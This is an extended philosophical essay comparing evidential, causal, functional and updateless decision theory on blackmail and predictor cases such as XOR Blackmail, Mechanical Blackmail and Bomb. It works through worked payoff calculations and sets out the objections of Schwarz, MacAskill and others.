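In a case called XOR Blackmail, payment has no effect at all on the harm. Levinstein and Soares, who credit the case to a 2015 paper by Soares and Fallenstein, use it to argue against EDT. A woman has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An accurate and honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay $1,000 on receiving his letter. The letter explains that he has sent it if and only if exactly one of the following is true:

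- the rumour is false, and she will pay on receiving the letter;
- the rumour is true, and she will not pay on receiving it.

("XOR" is short for "exclusive or", which means one or the other but not both.) Suppose that the letter arrives, the predictor never errs, and she cares only about money. If she pays, the letter can be true only if she has no termites, so under EDT paying is worth −$1,000. If she refuses, it can be true only if she has them, so refusing is worth −$1,000,000. A follower of EDT therefore pays. EDT can still recommend paying when the predictor is imperfect. If the rumour was as likely true as false beforehand and the predictor is 99% accurate, paying is worth −$11,000 under EDT and refusing −$990,000.

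Whether the house has termites is already settled, and her payment can't change it. If she assigns probability t to termites, refusing is worth −$1,000,000 × t and paying is worth $1,000 less, so under CDT she refuses.

A follower of FDT also refuses. Her decision procedure affects whether the predictor sends the letter, but not whether she has termites. Levinstein and Soares calculate the same $1,000 difference for FDT as for CDT, but they assume a payer loses $1,000 even when her house is infested. With a perfect predictor, a payer with termites receives no letter and pays nothing. If t is now the probability of termites before any letter is sent, the difference should be $1,000 × (1 − t). Refusing is still better unless the termites are certain. The table gives the results for a perfect predictor, with the probability of termites set at one half for CDT and FDT.

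| | Value of paying | Value of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | Pay |
| CDT | −$501,000 | −$500,000 | Refuse |
| FDT | −$500,500 | −$500,000 | Refuse |

Suppose 1,000 people would pay and 1,000 would refuse, and half the houses in each group have termites. The predictor writes to the 500 payers whose houses are sound and the 500 refusers whose houses are infested. Both groups have 500 infested houses, but the payers have also given away $500,000. Paying looks wise if we compare only the people who get letters, because all the refusers among them have termites and none of the payers do.

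Levinstein and Soares chose this case over the more familiar one, in which a brain lesion causes both smoking and cancer, partly because defenders of EDT have a standard reply to the lesion case. The reply is that a smoker can notice her own craving, and once she has taken it into account, choosing to smoke gives her no further evidence about the lesion. Here the evidence comes from a prediction of the choice itself, so noticing a craving would not remove it.

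Although the case has "blackmail" in its name, the letter isn't a threat. The opening post of *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* describes a blackmailer as someone whose decision leaves the victim with two options, both worse than if the blackmailer had done nothing. The predictor does not bring the termites or offer to remove them. If he had never written, the same houses would be infested. CDT can therefore consistently recommend refusing the predictor and paying the blackmailer in the running case, because only the blackmailer's target can prevent the harm by paying. FDT recommends refusing both, though being a refuser protects only against the blackmailer and not against termites.

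A causal decision theorist can thus agree with much of the ordinary advice against paying. The dispute with FDT is about a single threat that nobody else will hear of, where paying would prevent the harm and refusing would cause it. The target in this case has ordinary preferences and has not committed himself in advance to refusing.

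## How functional decision theory reaches refusal

Under FDT, such a target should still refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares show the reasoning with Mechanical Blackmail, the case of the unstoppable computer program, which comes from the same 2015 paper as XOR Blackmail. Once started, the program sends the target a letter demanding $1,000. If he does not pay in time, it publishes a secret that incriminates both him and the blackmailer, causing each of them $1,000,000 of damage. She predicts him perfectly and does not want to expose herself, so she starts the program only if she foresees that he would pay on receiving the letter.

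### The steps of the calculation

Yudkowsky and Soares represent an agent's picture of the world as a graph, in which an arrow runs from one variable to another if changing the first would change the second. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's method for reasoning with such graphs. To work out what an act would cause, the agent sets the value of one variable, recalculates every variable that can be reached from it by following the arrows, and leaves the rest unchanged.

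Under CDT, the agent sets the variable for his physical act. No arrow runs from the act to the blackmailer's decision, so the program is running and the letter is there whichever act he considers. He compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000 and pays.

FDT adds a variable to the graph for the output of the target's decision function when a letter arrives. One arrow runs from this variable to his act, because the function controls what he does. Another runs to the blackmailer's prediction, because she is working out what the function would output. Her prediction determines whether the program runs. The graph also has a variable for the function's output when no letter arrives, which controls what he does in that case.

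The target has received a letter, so he sets the variable for the output given a letter. He sets it first to "pay" and then to "refuse", and follows the arrows each time.

| | Output set to "pay" | Output set to "refuse" |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmailer's prediction | He would pay | He would refuse |
| Program | Runs, and the letter arrives | Never runs |
| What the target does | Pays | Goes about his day |
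| His loss | $1,000 | $0 |

He refuses because losing nothing is better than losing $1,000. He also would not want to switch to CDT for this one decision, because by the same calculation an agent who made that switch would attract more blackmail.

The target uses the letter to identify which variable to set, but he doesn't hold the letter fixed while he compares the two outputs. The reader whose comment led to the story of Alice and Fred found this baffling, and asked whether Fred should hallucinate a smaller sum in his pocket while he considers keeping the money. Yudkowsky and Soares would say he shouldn't. They compare these imagined scenarios to notes on scratch paper, which an agent uses to reach a decision but doesn't believe. Fred knows throughout that he has $20, just as the blackmailer's target knows he has a letter.

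Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses a whole policy, such as "refuse if a letter arrives", instead of a single output. They think the difference matters only in some cases with several agents, and their calculations use single outputs for simplicity.

### A blackmailer who makes mistakes

A perfect predictor would never send the letter to a follower of FDT, so Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a blackmailer who can err. They suppose that she sends the letter to 0.09% of people who would refuse, wrongly predicting that they will pay, and makes no other errors. Someone who would refuse then has an expected loss of $900, while someone who would pay always gets the letter and loses $1,000, so refusing is still better. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the target should pay if the chance of error is 0.011%, but this must be a slip for 0.11%, because a refuser's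 expected loss is only $110 at 0.011% but $1,100 at 0.11%.

In the running case, the blackmailer is equally accurate about payers and refusers. If her accuracy is a, a refuser receives a threat with probability 1 − a and then loses 9, while a payer receives one with probability a and then loses 1:

Value of refusing = −9(1 − a)

Value of paying = −a

The two are equal when a is 0.9.

| Accuracy (a) | Value of refusing | Value of paying | FDT's advice |
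|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −1.8 | −0.8 | Pay |
| 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | Either |
| 0.99 | −0.09 | −0.99 | Refuse |

These payoffs come from an online exchange between Schwarz and a defender of FDT. Schwarz had claimed that someone who faces the choice between submitting and refusing does far better by following CDT. The defender called this irrelevant because Stormy would know that a follower of FDT wouldn't pay, so he would never face that choice. Schwarz answered, as he did to the reader under his own post, that his blackmailer can err, and that a follower of FDT who does receive a threat clearly fares worse. The defender then let Stormy's accuracy vary and derived the threshold of 0.9.

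So the defender gave up the claim that FDT's followers never meet the bad outcome and argued instead that they meet it rarely enough. That is a better argument, but it did not persuade Schwarz. He thought most people would share his intuition about blackmail, and that a counter-intuitive view needs stronger arguments than an intuitive one. The calculation is not such an argument by itself. It shows that a policy of refusing has the better average when a is above 0.9. Schwarz can accept this, because he denies that a man who already has the letter should choose by that average.

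The threshold for other sums follows in the same way. Let d be the demand and L the damage from exposure. Refusing is worth −L(1 − a) and paying is worth −d × a, so refusing is better when

a > L / (L + d)

If utility is proportional to money, this gives the following results.

| Demand | Damage | Accuracy above which FDT says to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| $99,000 | $100,000 | 50.3% |
| $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 99.9% |
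| $1 | $1,000,000 | 99.9999% |

FDT therefore matches the feeling that one should resist a demand for $99,000 more readily than a demand for $1. CDT does not match it when the harm is $100,000 in both cases. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, FDT forbids paying the $1 only when the blackmailer errs less than about once in a million predictions. Schwarz stipulated that his blackmailer is extremely reliable, and he can make her that reliable, so his counterexample still holds. But a real target is unlikely to meet such a blackmailer.

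Accuracy is only a rough measure here, because the result depends on how much more often payers receive threats than refusers do. If a refuser receives a threat with probability f and a payer with probability h, refusing is better when f/h is less than d/L. For a demand (d) of $1,000 and damage (L) of $1,000,000, refusing is better only if refusers receive threats less than a thousandth as often as payers. A blackmailer who approaches only one payer in five would meet this condition if she approached fewer than one refuser in 5,000.

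The reader who wrote to Schwarz in October 2022 made the related point that calling a blackmailer fallible doesn't specify what she does when she isn't predicting correctly, and FDT's advice can depend on this. She might sometimes threaten people without considering what they are like. Suppose the target in the running case is equally likely to face a blackmailer who is 99% accurate or one who threatens everybody. Refusing is then worth about −4.5 on average and paying about −1, so under FDT the target should pay. The target should refuse only if fewer than about one blackmailer in ten threatens everybody.

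Her success must also come from working out how the target decides. Suppose a blackmailer threatens people whose fathers once paid a blackmailer, and this happens to separate payers from refusers 99% of the time. The target's decision function has no influence on what his father did, so a different output would not change whether she threatens him. Under FDT, he should therefore pay, however accurate she is. Most real blackmailers either know too little about their targets to reach the thresholds above or rely on clues like this, so a follower of FDT with no other reason to refuse would pay them.

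### Credit from scenarios without a refusal

Nobody refuses anything in the "refuse" column for Mechanical Blackmail, so Schwarz's complaint that FDT judges refusal by scenarios in which no one refuses applies directly. As he observes, a sentence of the form "if he were to refuse, he would refuse" is trivially true in English, so the column cannot describe what would happen if the target refused.

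The difficulty remains even if the blackmailer can err. If he is 99% accurate, supposing that the target's function outputs "refuse" gives a 99% chance of no threat and a 1% chance of a threat that the target refuses. The target loses only in the second case. Refusing has the higher expected value because of the first case, in which the target never gets the chance to refuse.

The natural reply is that the calculation evaluates an output or a policy, not an act. "Refuse if threatened" can be true of a man whom nobody threatens, as "brake if a child runs into the road" can be true of a driver on an empty road. Schwarz himself recommended this kind of change when he advised Yudkowsky and Soares to speak only of what FDT outputs. The change makes the right-hand column coherent, but it means that FDT no longer evaluates the act that the target now has to choose. A defender must then explain why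 the policy's value should decide between two acts when the policy has already failed to prevent the threat.

Another reply is that every theory of choice asks the agent to imagine something odd. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) concedes that the scenarios FDT imagines can seem strange when followed in detail, but treats them as conceptual tools that need not make literal sense. On this view, CDT's scenarios are just as strange, because its followers imagine their acts varying while every prediction of those acts stays the same, even when the predictor has direct access to how they decide. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336.

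Schwarz rejects the comparison. He says that when a follower of CDT imagines taking one box in Newcomb's problem, she also imagines her decision function outputting "take one box", not her body disobeying it. In the scenario she imagines, the predictor was wrong. He adds that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on Pearl's comparatively sketchy account of CDT and pass over the detailed ones by Lewis, Joyce and Skyrms, none of which uses impossible suppositions to evaluate ordinary options.

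Schwarz seems to be right if the blackmailer can make mistakes. If a man she threatens refuses to pay, she has made a mistake, which is unlikely but possible. If she cannot make mistakes, a follower of CDT does have to imagine something that the description of the case rules out. But then no one who would refuse ever receives a letter, so the case can't serve as a counterexample to FDT.

### Supposing that mathematics were different

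FDT's own suppositions are harder to defend. Since the target's function outputs "refuse", the "pay" column rests on a counterpossible, a supposition that is logically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a theory of counterpossibles "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians can reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, though either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. The target's question is also much narrower. He needs to know only how this blackmailer's prediction would change if his own function had a different output, and people answer questions like that fairly well.

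The comparison with mathematicians is imperfect. They don't know whether the twin prime conjecture is true, so when they suppose it false, their supposition may be correct. A follower of FDT who has worked through the blackmail case already knows which output the decision procedure gives, so considering the other output means supposing something they know is false.

Schwarz considers how mathematicians reason from suppositions they know or expect to be false. In a proof by contradiction, for example, they suppose that there is a largest prime and draw out the consequences until they reach an absurdity. But everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If we reasoned this way from the false supposition that FDT recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, we could conclude that the opaque box is empty, that it holds a million dollars and that it holds a round square.

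A related problem is that the target presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic while he supposes that his function has another output. Basic arithmetic entails that the function doesn't have that output, so he would be certain of some statements but not of what they entail, which the ordinary laws of probability forbid.

Yudkowsky and Soares avoid these problems in their formal statement of the theory by assuming that the agent already has the right graph. The rule is to choose the act a that maximises

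E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here V is the utility of the outcome, E its expected value, P the agent's beliefs, G the graph and x what the agent has observed. "Do" is Pearl's operation of setting a variable by hand, applied here to the output of the FDT function for those inputs. Once the graph includes an arrow from that output to the blackmailer's prediction, the rest of the calculation is routine. Pearl has a method for discovering causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody has an equivalent for arrows of this kind. Yudkowsky and Soares say that finding one is perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. In Mechanical Blackmail, they draw the arrow without such a method, because it is plainly needed.

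Schwarz also asks what else the target must suppose when he supposes that FDT says to pay this blackmailer. A claim about what FDT outputs is not limited to one place or time, so the target may also have to suppose that everyone who ever followed FDT in such a case paid. Schwarz also asks whether FDT's answers to other problems stay the same. If they don't, the theory might recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different situation.

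In a November 2022 comment, a reader described an aircraft with three identical autopilots and a circuit that follows the majority's command. If an autopilot uses CDT, its command makes no difference while the other two work, so its calculation depends on the rare case in which both have failed and the aircraft should divert to the nearest airport. FDT seems to do better, because each autopilot can treat its output as the output of all three. But the same function has been running many times a second throughout the flight, and the instruments have recorded the results. The reader argued that supposing a different output now would contradict those records, and that the aircraft would crash.

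Schwarz did not see why it would crash, since one can consistently suppose that the autopilots had issued other commands earlier too. He did find it crazy to evaluate a command only by its consequences in a situation one is sure is not the actual one. But he was troubled by a version in which three human pilots vote on the same data. Intuitively, they should all vote to fly on, yet CDT seems to tell each of them to vote for diverting. He called this "at first glance, perplexing". The example shows why someone might want a theory like FDT, and also how much of that theory is still unspecified.

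Schwarz suggests that the target could avoid the impossible suppositions by supposing that he is the kind of agent who refuses in this situation, since such agents are possible. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar variant, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. They reject it because the predictor is predicting the function she actually uses. To keep the prediction in line with her choice, she would have to imagine the predictor treating that function as if it behaved differently, which would again mean supposing something impossible.

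In the blackmail case, that rejection seems too quick. The blackmailer studied the target before deciding whether to threaten him, so if he had been a different sort of man, she would have predicted accordingly. This doesn't require any mathematical fact to be different. Yudkowsky and Soares need something stronger for agents who run the same function without any contact, like two calculators on opposite sides of the universe. The lack of a theory of counterpossibles is therefore a serious gap in FDT as a general theory, but a defender of refusing blackmail could manage without one. The theory she defended might then no longer be FDT, but something closer to the disposition-based theories of Justin Fisher and David Gauthier, which Schwarz says FDT closely resembles.

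### When two processes run the same algorithm

The arrow from the target's function to the blackmailer's prediction also assumes that the prediction would differ if the function's output did. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) that there is usually no fact about this, because a predictor will seldom run exactly the same algorithm as the person she is predicting. Suppose the target's algorithm had given an output that it mathematically could not give. He thinks there is no fact about whether the predictor's slightly different algorithm would then have given a different output too, and that without such a fact FDT recommends nothing.

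In a footnote, he exempts cases in which two algorithms' outputs are 100% correlated. This exemption would seem to let FDT give its verdict in Mechanical Blackmail, where the blackmailer never errs, but it would not help with the fallible blackmailers that the dispute is really about.

One answer is that the blackmailer doesn't need to run the target's algorithm or anything like it. As *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* points out, a predictor's decision function can take the agent's function as an input. Similarly, a meteorologist's forecast depends on how storms behave, even though the model that produces it is not a storm. This explains why we expect the prediction to change with the target's choice. But it doesn't settle exactly what to hold fixed when we suppose that the target's function had an impossible output. We could keep the blackmailer's forecasts accurate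 or keep every step of her calculation unchanged, but we may not be able to do both.

Bentham's Bulldog argues that if FDT used correlation to decide, it would become something its defenders reject. Suppose a predictor in Newcomb's problem looks only at whether you have a gene that is common among people who take both boxes. Learning that your algorithm takes one box would be evidence that you lack the gene, and so that you are about to be rich. Evidence of that kind isn't supposed to affect what FDT recommends. Counting only correlations between algorithms doesn't help, because a device that checks for the gene and fills the box accordingly is itself running an algorithm.

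He then quotes an objection of MacAskill's at length. MacAskill compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that puts a minus sign in front of every answer that would normally lack one, and leaves it out where we would expect it. If the minus sign means the same there as it does here, the foreign calculator is working out the negative of each sum, but if it marks positive numbers there, the two calculators are doing the same thing in different notation. MacAskill holds that there are only two physical processes here, and that whether they run the same algorithm depends on how we interpret them. He also worries about accidental matches. If some process in the US economy happened to have the same structure as FDT's algorithm, then supposing a different output would mean supposing a different economy, and the target would have to weigh that when deciding whether to pay a blackmailer.

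Bentham's Bulldog adds a puzzle about a prisoner's dilemma with someone who is psychologically identical to you until the moment you both choose, and who then defects. If you also defect, the two of you seem to have been running the same algorithm, so you should have cooperated. If you cooperate, you seem to have been running different algorithms, so you should have defected.

A reader of his essay replied that philosophers have long studied when a physical system implements a computation, and that David Chalmers's account of this may settle the calculator case. On the reader's view, the two calculators run the same algorithm but label the output differently. That is plausible for calculators, but it would be harder to say how much of a target's reasoning a human blackmailer reproduces when she assesses him, which FDT must quantify to apply the thresholds above.

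### A pragmatic version

In July 2026, a decision theorist sympathetic to FDT proposed a "pragmatic" version that does without a general theory of algorithms or counterpossibles. Its follower looks for a match between his own decision process and some process in the world. Two functions f and g match if one can be turned into the other by relabelling, so that

g(r(x)) = s(f(x))

where r relabels the inputs, s relabels the outputs, and both relabellings can be undone. The two calculators match, with s adding or removing the minus sign. The match need not cover everything the two processes do. For blackmail, it would be enough that the blackmailer's model of the target and the target himself respond alike to a threat.

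The agent proceeds in four steps:

1. He works out what CDT recommends and how much utility he can expect from it.
2. He searches for matches that are likely to be real.
3. For each match, he finds the best rule for turning what he observes into what he does, on the assumption that the matching process will follow the same rule. He weights the result by the probability that the match is real and, for the remaining probability, assumes that the world ignores his choice as CDT says.
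4. If the best of these rules beats CDT's recommendation, he adopts it. Otherwise he does what CDT recommends.

The search uses ordinary methods. A faithful simulation of the agent and the same program running on another machine are easy cases. With an unfamiliar system, the agent can try many inputs and look for one on which it behaves differently from him. If someone claims to be a good predictor, he can check her record and run randomised trials to find out whether she tracks how people decide or only a trait that correlates with how they decide.

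Suppose the target in the running case assigns probability q to the blackmailer having modelled him accurately, and believes that she threatens everybody if she hasn't. If he pays when threatened, he loses 1 either way. If he refuses, he loses nothing when she has modelled him accurately and 9 when she hasn't, so refusing has an expected value of −9(1 − q). Refusing is therefore better than paying when q is more than 8/9, or about 89%.

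This deals with several of the objections. The calculators don't need a single correct interpretation, because the agent can use any relabelling that works. Nobody has found a match between a person's brain and the US economy that the person could exploit, so the agent may ignore the possibility. The gene is excluded because no test would show it changing with the agent's decision. Where the agent finds no useful match, he follows CDT.

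MacAskill also complained that FDT's advice must change abruptly at some point as we imagine increasingly sophisticated predictors. Under the pragmatic version, such changes are acceptable and occur where a useful match appears or disappears. The advice can change in either direction. Against a predictor who simulates him, the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, but an agent clever enough to detect whether he is being simulated would take one box in the simulation and two in reality. By the same reasoning, a clever enough blackmail target would refuse in the simulation and pay if a real threat arrived.

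But the proposal does not settle whether the target should refuse. The calculation with q treats the threat as uncertain, even though he has already received one. If he holds the threat fixed, refusing is worth −9 whatever the value of q, and the best rule is to pay. He can use the matches to identify which processes in the world follow his decision, but they don't determine whether he should compare rules by what he could have expected before the threat or by what he can expect now. He and the causal decision theorist disagree about which comparison to use. According to a remark in the proposal, its follower even falls back on CDT when others use predictions to extort from him. Taken literally, this means he would pay in the running case, although the same author defends refusal as part of a good policy.

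That defence relies on a comparison with game theory. A blackmailer has to predict how her target would respond to a threat she may never make. The author holds that such a predictor is in effect another player responding to the target's strategy. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the split, but if she rejects it, neither gets anything. People who reject insulting offers lose money each time they receive one, but they receive fewer because proposers expect them to refuse. On this view, refusing a blackmailer who wrongly expected payment is a similar loss, and it comes from following a strategy that does well overall. A causal decision theorist can accept all of that and still hold that someone who has received an insulting offer, and has nobody left to deter, should take the money. The author concedes that the word "rational" does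 not settle whether to judge the target by his policy or by what he does once threatened.

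## When the outcome of each act is certain

MacAskill thinks a simple principle settles the question in favour of judging what the target does after the threat. The principle, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, is that an agent should choose the act with the highest utility when she is certain which state of the world she is in and how much utility each act would bring her. She has no uncertain outcomes to average over, so she doesn't need a theory of expected utility to decide. MacAskill regards the principle as a basic constraint on any plausible decision theory.

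A blackmail target who has read the demand meets both conditions. He knows that the blackmailer has threatened him, that paying will give him −1 and that refusing will give him −9. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, he should pay. If the blackmailer is 99% accurate, a follower of FDT refuses, because even after receiving a demand he still gives weight to the chance that none arrives.

The principle gives critics of FDT a shorter argument than the causal one, because they don't have to claim that an agent should judge acts by what they cause. Followers of EDT deny that claim, but they too pay once a threat has arrived. A philosopher who takes one box in Newcomb's problem can therefore use the principle against FDT without changing her mind about that problem.

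Guaranteed Payoffs also covers fewer cases than CDT. A target with an unopened letter, which may be a demand or a gas bill, doesn't yet know his situation, so the principle doesn't apply to him. CDT and EDT agree about what he should do only after he opens the letter. Before then, deciding to pay is better under CDT, but under EDT deciding to refuse is evidence that the letter is a gas bill. With a 99% accurate blackmailer, refusing is therefore worth −0.09 under EDT and paying −0.99, as under FDT.

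One might object that nobody should be completely certain of an empirical fact. MacAskill replies that agents are certain of whatever counts as their evidence, and that a similar principle could require only near-certainty. The blackmail case requires much less than that, since paying is the better choice if the blackmailer has more than a one in nine chance of carrying out the threat.

### A bomb in the left-hand box

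MacAskill's main example is Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb, and if he takes it he will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of the agent to see which box he would take. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted he would take Right, and nothing there if she predicted he would take Left. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note saying that she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. The agent has a happy life. He is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict his choices again.

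Under CDT, EDT and Guaranteed Payoffs, he should pay the $100. Under FDT, he should take Left if he has ordinary values, even though he can see the bomb. Let D be how bad burning to death is for him, in units where losing $1 counts as 1. If his decision procedure outputs "Right", he loses 100. If it outputs "Left", the bomb is there only if the predictor made a mistake, so his expected loss is D divided by a trillion trillion. "Left" is therefore better unless burning to death is worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars. People cross busy roads for much less than $100 and at much greater risk, so few of them can consistently value their lives that highly.

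MacAskill finds this advice much less plausible than the worst-looking advice of either CDT or EDT. Bentham's Bulldog agrees, and describes the agent as setting himself on fire for no benefit. Defenders of FDT have told him that this is unfair, because an agent whose algorithm takes Left is better off. He answers that the agent knows, when he acts, that no benefits will follow from taking Left.

Bomb has nearly the same structure as blackmail. Taking Right, like paying the blackmailer, means accepting a small loss to prevent a large one. In each case the predictor prepares the large loss only if she expects the agent to accept the small one, so an agent who won't accept it faces the large loss only if she predicted wrongly. But the predictor in Bomb wants nothing from the agent, so the agent has nobody to be angry with. In blackmail, anger at the blackmailer may make refusing to pay seem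 more reasonable than it is.

### The sleeper's leg

In 2026, Bentham's Bulldog added a case that doesn't require the predictor to make a mistake. Everyone is in a deep sleep. A predictor who is 99.9% accurate simulates you to find out whether, thirty years after waking, you would painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit. He wakes you, which is very good for you, only if he predicts that you would. Thirty years after he wakes you, you have to decide whether to cut off your leg.

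Suppose there are 1,000 people who would cut off the leg and 1,000 who would not. The predictor wakes 999 of those who would and one of those who would not. If being awake is worth even slightly more than a leg, the people who would cut do better on average, so FDT recommends cutting. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, you should keep the leg, since you are certainly awake already and cutting it off wouldn't change that.

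In Bomb and blackmail, a defender of FDT can point out that its followers almost never suffer the large loss. This isn't true in the leg case, where nearly everyone who would cut off the leg wakes and has to do it. The defender can still say that these people have had thirty years of life in return, and that almost nobody who would have kept the leg ever woke. However, the sleeper has those years whether or not he now cuts off the leg.

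Several readers of MacAskill's essay objected to his principle with a case of the same form, Parfit's hitchhiker. A man is dying in the desert, and a driver who is good at predicting people will take him to town only if she expects him to pay her $1,000 when they arrive. Once he is in town, he is certain to live whether or not he pays, so under Guaranteed Payoffs he should keep the money. The readers objected that a man who would keep the money never gets the lift. Their example is more appealing than the leg, but perhaps only because the driver has done the man a service and deserves the money, while nobody gains anything from the leg.

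### How much the stakes contribute

*A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems*, an essay in defence of FDT, objects that Bomb only makes the outcomes of older cases more extreme. One could make CDT look bad in the same way, by changing Newcomb's problem so that the extra box contains one cent and the predictor gives eternal bliss to those who leave it behind.

A reader of MacAskill's essay suspected that Bomb exploits a general weakness in how people think about tiny risks. The reader thought most people wouldn't press a button that pays $100 but has a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death, though that case involves no predictor and has nothing to do with FDT. The reader suggested a fairer test that replaces the bomb with a $1,000 fine and makes the predictor less accurate.

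If she is wrong 5% of the time, outputting "Left" costs $50 on average and outputting "Right" costs $100, so FDT still recommends Left. An agent who can see the fine in the left-hand box then loses $1,000 when he could have lost $100. That looks like a mistake but no longer a crazy one, so the extreme stakes seem to explain some of the force of Bomb but not all of it. The button case also differs from Bomb, because someone deciding whether to press the button faces a tiny risk of burning, while the agent in Bomb can see the bomb and is certain to burn if he takes Left. A tendency to exaggerate tiny risks can't explain why people think he should avoid a certain death.

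The same is true of Schwarz's blackmailer, who demands $1 and threatens ruin. If the demand were 1 and the harm 9, refusing would be less shocking, but it would still be wrong under Guaranteed Payoffs.

### Judging by the odds before the threat

Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of MacAskill's essay, agrees that FDT recommends Left but denies that this is bizarre. He thinks we should judge a theory by the expected utility of its recommendations under the prior, meaning the problem's probabilities before the agent observes anything. By those probabilities, the odds are a trillion trillion to one that someone who would take Left does better than someone who would take Right. Demski compares MacAskill's complaint to that of a gambler who accepts a bet at such odds, loses, and then calls it a bad bet.

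Demski also proposes that anyone who poses a decision problem should have in mind a definite way that agents get into it, which he calls the construction, and should judge theories by how agents fare under the whole construction. In the running case, the construction is the blackmailer's procedure, under which refusers lose less on average than payers if she is 99% accurate. A bare choice between losing 1 and losing 9, with no predictor, would be a different problem for a follower of FDT, who would take the smaller loss. Followers of CDT and EDT would treat it as the same problem the target faces.

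Demski explains the difference in terms of game theory. Game theorists usually require a good strategy to be the best one from every point that play might reach, including the start. UDT requires it to be the best only from the start. Guaranteed Payoffs applies the usual requirement at a point where the agent knows everything that matters.

Another commenter, Vaniver, who had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*, compared critics of FDT to people who call the passengers on a crashed plane morons for boarding it. But the passengers boarded before anything had gone wrong. The agent in Bomb is more like someone who sees from the gate that the engine is on fire and boards anyway because planes rarely crash. Demski's gambler also placed his bet before he knew the result, whereas the blackmail target still has his money when he learns that the blackmailer has misjudged him.

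Vaniver's other example is closer to the blackmail case, because the agent chooses after seeing the result. A good predictor offers you a bet on a fair coin that pays you $2 if you win and costs you $1 if you lose. Nobody enforces the bet, but she pays winners only if she predicts that they would have paid her had they lost. Suppose you lose the bet. Under Guaranteed Payoffs you should keep your dollar, because paying gains you nothing. Yet people who would pay gain 50 cents on average from such bets, while people who wouldn't pay gain nothing. Defenders of FDT think you should pay and followers of CDT or EDT think you shouldn't, so the example illustrates Demski's criterion but gives opponents little reason to accept it. Vaniver conceded that considering everything, rather than only what lies downstream of a choice, needs a justification, and that the case for it was not as compelling as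 he would like.

Demski's criterion also depends on where the problem starts. Vaniver wrote that FDT should do well from the "natural" starting point, but some cases have no obvious one. Suppose a blackmailer threatened people at random in previous years, but this year chooses her targets using predictions tested for accuracy. Whether the target should refuse may depend on whether the problem begins when he learns that such blackmailers exist or with this year's assessment. Schwarz would avoid this difficulty by rejecting the criterion. He prefers to ask which theory gives better results across many decision problems, regardless of how they arose, though he admits he can't prove that this test is better.

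MacAskill tried to refute the criterion with a choice of sandwiches. Suppose your prior was that you prefer avocado to hummus, but you have since tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. He argued that the criterion recommends avocado, which has the higher expected utility according to the prior, even though you should obviously have the hummus.

Demski replied that the criterion applies to policies, which can respond to evidence. Say the sandwich you prefer is worth 1 and the other 0, and you began 70% confident that you would prefer avocado.

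| Policy | Expected utility by the prior |
|---|---|
| Always choose avocado | 0.7 |
| Always choose hummus | 0.3 |
| Choose whichever you turn out to prefer | 1 |

The third policy is the best, so someone who finds that she prefers hummus should choose hummus. The criterion therefore doesn't ignore evidence, and MacAskill's example fails. But the criterion still takes into account the situations that the evidence rules out. This makes no difference to the choice of sandwich, because nobody decides what to offer you by predicting how you will respond to the taste. It matters in the blackmail case because a policy of paying when blackmailed makes demands more likely.

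### What the simulated agent sees

Wei Dai, who devised UDT, pointed out that MacAskill does not say whether the agent in the predictor's simulation saw a bomb, which is an important omission from his description of Bomb.

Suppose the simulated agent saw an empty left-hand box. The real agent can adopt the policy of taking Left if it is empty and Right if it contains a bomb. The simulated agent then takes Left, so the predictor almost always leaves the box empty, and the real agent pays $100 only on the very rare occasions when the predictor is wrong. No policy does better, so under UDT an agent who sees a bomb should take Right, as Guaranteed Payoffs requires. The theories conflict only if the simulated agent saw a bomb, because only then did the predictor test how the agent responds to one.

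Commenters on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* discussed a further problem with the note. An agent could decide to do the opposite of whatever it predicts. A predictor who always left him a truthful note would then always be wrong about him, so she couldn't also have an error rate of one in a trillion trillion. One commenter concluded that FDT would recommend Right on most ways of filling in the details. The essay itself argues, in reply to MacAskill, that the agent can't be certain of burning because he might be the simulation. A commenter answered that the predictor could study the agent's brain instead of simulating him, and that FDT would apparently still recommend Left.

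*A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* repairs the description by having the predictor work out what the agent would do if he found a bomb and what he would do if he found none. She plants the bomb if he would take Right in either case. Only an agent who would take Left in both cases can expect an empty box, so FDT recommends Left after all. Dai's question shows that the original wording is incomplete, but critics can complete it and keep their counterexample. The blackmail case doesn't have this problem, because the blackmailer predicts how the target would respond to the demand he actually receives.

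### Situations that a refuser makes impossible

Another reply is that the troublesome situation cannot arise. Soares develops this reply in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an exchange with an anonymous correspondent published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He begins with an agent who can take either $1 or $100. A cosmic ray has a tiny chance of striking her brain and making her do the opposite of what she would normally do. If she learns that this has happened, she will have to spend $1,000 on a hospital visit. According to the description, she knows that she will take the $100 if and only if a ray strikes her.

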